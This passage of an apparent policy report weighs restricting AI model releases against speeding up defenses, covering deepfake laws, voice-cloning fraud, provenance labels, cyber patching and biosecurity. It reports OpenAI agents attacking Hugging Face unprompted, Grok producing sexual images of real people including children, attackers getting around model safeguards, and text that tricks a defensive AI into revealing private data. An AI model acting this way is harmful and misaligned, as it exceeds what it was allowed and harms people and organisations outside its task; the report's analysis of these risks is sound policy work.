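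A staged release can also fail quickly. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but somebody leaked the model's parameters 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Intimate deepfakes

In December 2017 journalists reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos with freely available AI software. Reddit banned the main forum for such videos about two months later, but the software had already spread. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to fake ones in July 2019. National and EU-wide measures took much longer.

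| Step | Date | Time since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act becomes US law, and publishing such images becomes a federal crime | 19 May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
| US platforms must remove images on request | 19 May 2026 | 8 years 5 months |
| EU ban on tools that make them applies | 2 December 2026 | 9 years |

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act covers both real and fake images. Platforms have 48 hours after a valid request to remove an image and any identical copies they know of. They face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026).

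Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn recount that around the start of 2026, users of X asked its chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. Platforms were still in the year they had been given to prepare. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok helped create millions of sexually explicit images. Even with an earlier compliance date, the law might not have covered all the pictures people objected to. Many showed victims in bikinis, and an ordinary swimsuit photo would probably fall outside the law's definition of an intimate image, according to National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026).

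#### Have the laws had an effect?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the platforms' duties on the first day it could. It opened a complaints website and had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). Newsroom America reported a day later that the FTC had also warned a dozen websites. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) gave victims instructions for reporting platforms that missed the 48-hour deadline.

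These steps show that the agency is active, but they don't show whether platforms remove images faster. To show that, the FTC would have to publish the share of valid requests that platforms met within 48 hours. Even a share of 100% would leave out people who never learn that an image of them exists, because platforms have to remove an image only after they receive a request.

The EU ban instead targets the tools used to make non-consensual AI-generated nudes. Companies may not sell or operate AI systems for making such images, or offer systems without adequate safeguards against this use. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, depending on which legal limit applies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

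On the first day of the EU's ban, people there could still open nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. That count is more useful as a baseline for later measurements than as a way to judge the ban. Enforcement will be difficult at first because Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the required national regulators, and eleven other countries had only temporary ones. Many of the sites' operators may also be outside the EU. The European Commission sent questions that day to Google, Apple and Meta, which can make the tools harder to find even when the Commission cannot reach the operators.

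Free-speech law can slow these measures too. Minnesota passed its own ban on undressing tools, and Grok's developer, xAI, sued to block it in July 2026. Masnick, who condemns the tools, argues that the law is probably unconstitutional because it is so broad.

### Voice cloning and fraud

In April 2017 the Canadian start-up Lyrebird demonstrated software that could imitate a person's voice from about a minute of recorded speech. Two years later, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to criminals after a call from someone who sounded like his boss. The company's insurer blamed voice-cloning software. The public could make convincing clones cheaply and easily from January 2023, when ElevenLabs opened its voice service. Within days, people were using it to make celebrities appear to say offensive things.

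Some banks introduced voice recognition to identify customers by phone. In 2017 a BBC reporter's twin got into the reporter's HSBC account by imitating his voice, and in 2023 a journalist got into his own Lloyds account with an AI clone of his voice. Banks can require a second form of identification, such as a code or an approved device. The US Treasury's financial crime unit recommended such checks in a November 2024 alert on deepfake fraud.

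Extra checks do little when customers make the payment themselves because they believe a relative is in trouble. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment companies to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000, with the sender's and recipient's companies each paying half. This gives both companies a reason to stop suspicious transfers, whether or not the voice was fake.

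To combat caller-ID fraud, American regulators required large telephone companies to start digitally signing calls by June 2021. The signatures help confirm the caller's number but not the voice. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission ruled 18 days later that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so automated calls that use them generally need the recipient's consent. It later fined the consultant behind the calls $6 million.

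That ruling came almost seven years after Lyrebird's demonstration but only about a year after cloning became cheap. The regulator could act quickly because it was interpreting an existing law. The ruling lets it punish callers it can identify, but criminals who already ignore fraud laws have little reason to ask for consent. In September 2026 the FTC was still considering changing its own impersonation rule to address advertising practices that may help such scams.

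### Provenance labels

A different approach is to record where a file came from rather than guess from its appearance. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in February 2021 and published its first standard about a year later. Cameras, editing programs and AI tools that follow the standard attach a signed record of how the file was made and changed. Platforms can read this record and show a label.

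The publication Indicator posted AI-made images and videos on five large platforms in autumn 2025. The platforms labeled 169 of 516 posts, about a third. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026:

| Platform | Share labeled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) |

Pinterest had labeled 55% in the first audit, so the share it missed fell from 45% to 33% in about five months. At that pace the missed share would halve every 11 months, though the two audits used different posts.

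Labels often disappear because companies use different systems. Meta's image tool marked its pictures with a property from an older standard, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't recognize it, according to IPTC, the standards body for the news industry. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee, but membership doesn't guarantee that a company's tools will attach C2PA records. Meta was already a member when Indicator found that its tool didn't seem to attach them.

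Adoption among publishers is much lower. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* counted C2PA records on 15 of 6,845 images, mostly from news websites, by July 2026. Four of the 15 were on IPTC's own site. Publishers can also accidentally remove or break the record when their systems compress an image.

Even Indicator's figures overstate how well labels protect against deliberate deception. Its reporters used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all promised to mark their output, but a forger can choose a tool that adds no mark. Labels work better for honest publishers who want to prove a picture is real, but only once enough publishers use them that a missing label looks suspicious.

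### Why these defenses were slow

No single company could solve the problem. One company makes an image tool, another hosts it, an app store distributes it, a payment service collects the fees and a social network spreads the results. Each could reasonably expect another to act first. Labels on AI-made files fail for the same reason, because toolmakers gain little from adding them unless platforms check for them, and platforms have little reason to check when few tools add them.

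The harm also fell on people with little influence over these companies. A deepfake victim had to find and report the image on every site, while a platform lost almost nothing by responding slowly. Similarly, in Arora, Telang and Xu's model of software patches, the software maker delays because it bears only part of its users' losses. Britain's reimbursement rule and fines under the Take It Down Act move some of the cost to companies that can prevent the harm.

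Text detectors also became less effective as AI models improved. Only some cyber and biological defenses have this problem. A correct patch keeps working when attackers get a better AI model, although they may use that model to find other flaws, and a respirator filters a new virus as well as an old one. DNA screening software, however, needed an update to catch AI-redesigned toxins, which took ten months, and new design tools may make further updates necessary.

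Responsibility is usually clearer in software and DNA synthesis. Most programs have a maintainer who can repair them, and a limited number of suppliers make most synthetic DNA. Abandoned devices and suppliers that skip screening are more like deepfakes, because the people at risk cannot fix the problem themselves.

The seven and a half years before the Take It Down Act are a poor guide to how quickly lawmakers would respond to a sudden disaster. Deepfakes harmed people one at a time, so lawmakers could easily put off acting. A major cyberattack or epidemic would get their attention much faster, just as the Biden calls got the attention of the telephone regulator, but a law passed afterward would come too late for the first victims. Deepfakes at least gave lawmakers many smaller cases to learn from before the tools became widespread.

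## Is it better to lengthen the delay or speed up the defense?

For cyberattacks, faster defense is probably the better investment, because restricting a model gains only months and much of the slow defensive work doesn't require that model. The case for delay is stronger in biology, where defenders have fewer ways to speed up.

### How long should restrictions last?

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a policy of nonproliferation, the term governments use for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. As Toner describes their plan, governments would track advanced chips, developers would secure the parameters of dangerous models, and safeguards would stop models from helping attackers. The restrictions would have no end date.

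Toner accepts the plan's premises that AI could make massive attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. If so, a defense that stops 95% of attempts isn't good enough, and keeping the capability from attackers altogether looks like the safer goal.

One objection to lengthening the delay is that it becomes harder every year, as matching a given capability gets cheaper. Chip controls can limit who builds the largest clusters, but they can't stop someone from using eight chips in a basement. Governments would have to watch more and more people while achieving less.

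Toner would restrict models only temporarily and use that time, the adaptation buffer, to prepare. This can work even if every restriction eventually fails, as long as defenders finish first. She suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want something similar, such as delaying open-weight releases by a year or two. The main danger is that the time runs out early. Somebody might discover a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, and restricting new models would not help against that.

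Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, would rely on restrictions even less. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue for resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from attacks. A restriction, by contrast, depends on a single barrier, and one discovery that makes training cheaper could remove it. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that test software with huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no person can match, and anyone can download them. Defenders have still benefited, partly because they have better access to their own systems.

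The comparison with fuzzers is imperfect, because a fuzzer only finds a crash, while Claude Mythos Preview can also turn it into a working attack. Resilience also requires legislators, agencies and thousands of operators to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at organizing this. They accept that short restrictions can give defenders time, so they differ from Toner mostly in emphasis.

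### Who should have access in the meantime?

Ee and Kraprayoon support restricted releases but want governments to help many more defenders than the partners who get access first. They propose a program modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Officials would first choose whom to help, either companies with many customers, such as cloud and security providers, or services whose failure would have serious consequences, such as water, power and transport. Developers and national laboratories would then turn AI models into finished tools and test them on copies of real control systems. Engineers would work inside hospitals and utilities to install the tools.

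This plan deals directly with adoption, often the slowest stage in software. But the evidence for it consists of examples, and the plan needs the kind of government coordination that Kapoor and Narayanan find lacking. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* adds that the best results for AI-based defenses still come mostly from pilots and controlled tests. Such defenses can also create new weaknesses. For example, an attacker can write text that causes a defensive system to reveal private information.

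The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues for releasing most models to everyone. The author worries that companies use new models internally, including for AI research, long before the public can. Delaying release without delaying internal use widens this gap. Society then has less chance to understand what is coming, and a few companies hold the most powerful tools. Mythos Preview was already in use inside Anthropic on 24 February 2026, and the author thinks Anthropic should have released it soon after training.

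The obvious objection is that if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers who got around its safeguards could have used it to build exploits about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and before the partners had fixed what the model found. The author judged the risk of catastrophe from models of this level to be low, and accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short run, but considers the effect over one to five years unclear. The author also acknowledges that a public release lets rival developers use the model to speed up their own research.

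### Slowing development itself

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time well.

Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then having companies in democracies agree on limits, and finally seeking agreements with other governments.

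Unlike a restricted release, a slowdown of this kind postpones the next dangerous capability for everyone but doesn't give defenders more time once that capability appears. They might even have less time if developers outside the agreement keep going and catch up. A slowdown would leave more time between threats, which would help with Toner's worry about several arriving together. Amodei wants the time mainly for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend, rather than for patches or vaccines.

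According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed that a slower pace was necessary, and Microsoft's chief executive supported the idea of independent auditors. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says that neither OpenAI's Sam Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed the whole plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

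Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for it to slow down. His objection is about who sets the pace, so a slower pace could still be useful if governments set it.

On 30 November, Amodei made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its future models. Anthropic would try a 14-day version voluntarily. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

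Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median results from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies apply the waiting period to every small improvement. Even so, the delays are much shorter than a year or two. Delaying one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and wants a pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the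 Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws, but considers Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate.

### What the choice depends on

#### Do defenders prepare before the public sees the danger?

The AI Futures Project expects society to react better to models people can use, while Toner thinks defenders can start work from a forecast. Small groups of specialists have prepared in private after warnings about problems they could fix themselves. Anthropic's partners fixed more flaws than before, and the makers of DNA screening software updated their products during the Paraphrase Project.

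Measures that need new laws or public money are harder to prepare this way, because legislators have to justify spending on a danger that voters can't see. But public exposure doesn't guarantee action. Intimate deepfakes circulated openly for more than seven years before the United States passed a federal law against them. Developers can also publish test results and warnings without releasing the model, though outsiders then have less chance to find out what it can do.

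#### Does early access reach weak defenders?

Giving large software companies access protects weaker organizations only indirectly. A hospital benefits from a fix in Windows once it installs the update, and a small business that moves its data to a cloud service gets much of the protection large companies have. CSIS thinks the move to cloud services may already be reducing the risk to small businesses. Neither Windows updates nor cloud services help much with an old control system in a water plant, which may need repairs designed for that plant. The operators often lack money, expertise and a sense of urgency, and security companies have little reason to build products for such a small, fragmented market.

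Wider access doesn't remove this obstacle. Lbath and colleagues found that 10,326 different people received credit in public vulnerability records for finding flaws between January and October 2026, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. People with no earlier credits received 70% of the total. This suggests that AI tools have let many newcomers find flaws. However, the usual time to fix a reported flaw stayed about the same.

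#### Can a newer model defend against an older one?

If attackers are always a few months behind, defenders could in principle use the newest model to find every flaw that the attackers' older model can find. Whether this works depends on how many flaws there are, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose defenders fix 95% of the flaws that the older model could find in a program. On average, one remains if there were 20, and about 100 remain if there were 2,000.

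Older studies differ on whether the supply of flaws in software can run out. Lbath and colleagues cite one that found no clear decline in flaws in mature software and another that found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. Researchers reported severe flaws that were at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often in the second half of 2026 as in 2025. There is no sign that the supply is running out, although the age is known for only 2–3% of flaws outside the Linux kernel.

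The AI Futures Project considers a version of this strategy in which companies never release anything close to the frontier, so that defenders keep as large an advantage as possible. It might be the best way to deal with misuse, but it would be expensive and require discipline. If a much better model became public anyway, perhaps through theft, society would be less prepared than if public models had improved in small steps.

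#### What does delay cost?

Ee and Kraprayoon list three drawbacks of restricting access: people wait longer for useful and sometimes life-saving products, outsiders can't check a developer's claims, and organizations are split into those with access and those without. Kapoor and Narayanan worry more about government power. To keep a capability restricted indefinitely, officials might have to license models and control what researchers publish, then do the same for the next technology. They point to American restrictions on encryption software, which the courts and the government later rolled back. Encryption then made online banking and shopping possible.

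None of these writers measures the drawbacks of restricting a model's release, but the drawbacks clearly grow with the length of the restriction. A four-month restriction delays anything only that model can do by four months, while people keep using other models. CSIS supports the 30-day government review before release that President Trump called for in June 2026. It considers 30 days long enough to test for dangerous abilities and short enough to preserve most of the commercial benefit.

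Concentration of power depends less on the length of the delay. A company that withholds a model for 30 days can use it to build a better one, and so begin the next restriction with a larger lead. The waiting period Amodei proposes addresses this problem directly, unlike restrictions that apply only to public release.

### Ways to shorten the lead time

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defenses against AI-assisted hacking. They called the evidence strong only if the defense had improved security in real use, the result had been confirmed, and the evidence didn't come only from a company selling the product. Only memory-safe programming languages qualified. They graded the evidence for access controls on AI models as weak. No study tested any of the 15 defenses against attackers who use language models.

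| Method | Stage it shortens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting at a forecast or test threshold | Recognition | Arguments and examples |
| Funding before demand exists | Design, testing and production | Examples in cyber defense, no measured effect |
| AI-written patches with human review | Design and testing | Moderate |
| Automatic updates | Distribution and adoption | Moderate |
| Memory-safe code | Reduces the number of flaws that need a patch | Strong |

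In the exposure model, starting defensive work a day earlier helps as much as delaying attackers by a day, but it is hard to know what to prepare for. CSIS explains that an AI model's overall ability grows fairly predictably with computing power, but nobody can reliably predict which skills will improve most. Testing a finished model is more reliable, though it leaves less time to prepare.

A test threshold also has to lead to action outside the company. Developers' safety frameworks already set thresholds for cyber and biological abilities, but these mainly determine which safeguards the developer adds before release. Reaching a threshold could also trigger government funding or alerts to hospitals.

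Governments can fund defensive tools before there is demand for them. The research agency ARPA-H is spending more than $40 million on UPGRADE, a program to build tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment. One team is building a digital copy of a hospital to test the tools on. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished. Lbath and colleagues would spend more on reviewing reports and writing patches than on finding further flaws, because so many reported flaws remain unfixed.

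Linux developers accepted all the fixes that one AI agent adapted for older versions of the kernel. Maintainers accepted 69% of the AI-written patches from Patch the Planet, a program that also sends them reports in bulk. In a test on real vulnerabilities, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, while two OpenAI models fixed 81–84%. Defenders can therefore get much of this help without access to a restricted model.

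Checking patches is harder to automate than writing them. In one test, an AI judge disagreed with a careful human reviewer on 15% of fixes. In another, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities. People still have to review the patches, which may explain why writing them faster hasn't yet visibly shortened the time from report to fix.

Silent, automatic updates already speed up patching on personal computers. Organizations probably have more to gain, since a patch for programs on employees' computers can take over six months to reach 90% of machines. But a faulty update spreads faster when nobody tests it first. Dividing software into isolated parts can limit the damage until a patch arrives. After Chrome began separating websites from one another, reports of one type of flaw that let a site reach another's data fell from nine to two in six months.

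**Memory-safe code.** Languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or changes the wrong part of its memory. These errors made up 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and less than 20% in 2025. The share could also have fallen because other flaws became more common, but the drop is still the best evidence for any of the methods.

However, it took six years, and the strong evidence is about new code. The largest older programs that AI has so far translated into Rust are a few thousand lines long, far smaller than an operating system. Memory-safe code can therefore do little during a four-month delay. Over a decade, it could reduce the number of exploitable flaws enough that defenders with newer models might find most of those that remain.

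### Why biology is harder to speed up

Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, discusses a RAND analysis that identifies five differences between biological attack and defense:

- **Speed:** a pathogen copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines.
- **Cost:** one vial of a dangerous pathogen is much cheaper than billions of vaccine doses.
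- **Choice:** an attacker can pick any of more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, or engineer a new one, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- **Failure:** attackers can keep trying until somebody catches or deters them, but one successful release could cause a pandemic.
- **Resources:** defenders have more money and better facilities, and can mostly work in the open.

A tool that helps attackers and defenders equally leaves attackers ahead, because defenders still have to deploy their defense. AI for designing proteins, for example, can speed up work on both vaccines and pathogens, but a vaccine still has to go through trials, manufacturing and delivery. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine's sequence in two days, so even instant design would have saved only two days.

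Moulange would prioritize tools that mainly help defenders. One is microbial forensics, which aims to show whether somebody engineered a pathogen and which laboratory it came from. This could deter attackers who fear retaliation, but it would be less of a deterrent to those who don't expect to survive or don't care about being identified. Surveillance and respirators also help defenders much more than attackers.

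Moulange also warns that publishing a tool doesn't make anyone faster. He says its makers should check that vaccine developers want it, give them early versions and measure whether their work improves. Researchers have run randomized trials of whether AI helps novices in the laboratory, and Moulange wants similar trials with expert defenders. When he wrote, many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had no special access to the leading companies' models. Commercial demand is also unreliable. GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years developing a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely put it aside for a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

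Models can also refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much, the AI Futures Project notes, whereas people who protect software often need the same help as attackers. Refusals lose their value once attackers can download a comparable model without safeguards. But an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so DNA synthesis screening can continue to delay attacks after the capability has spread.
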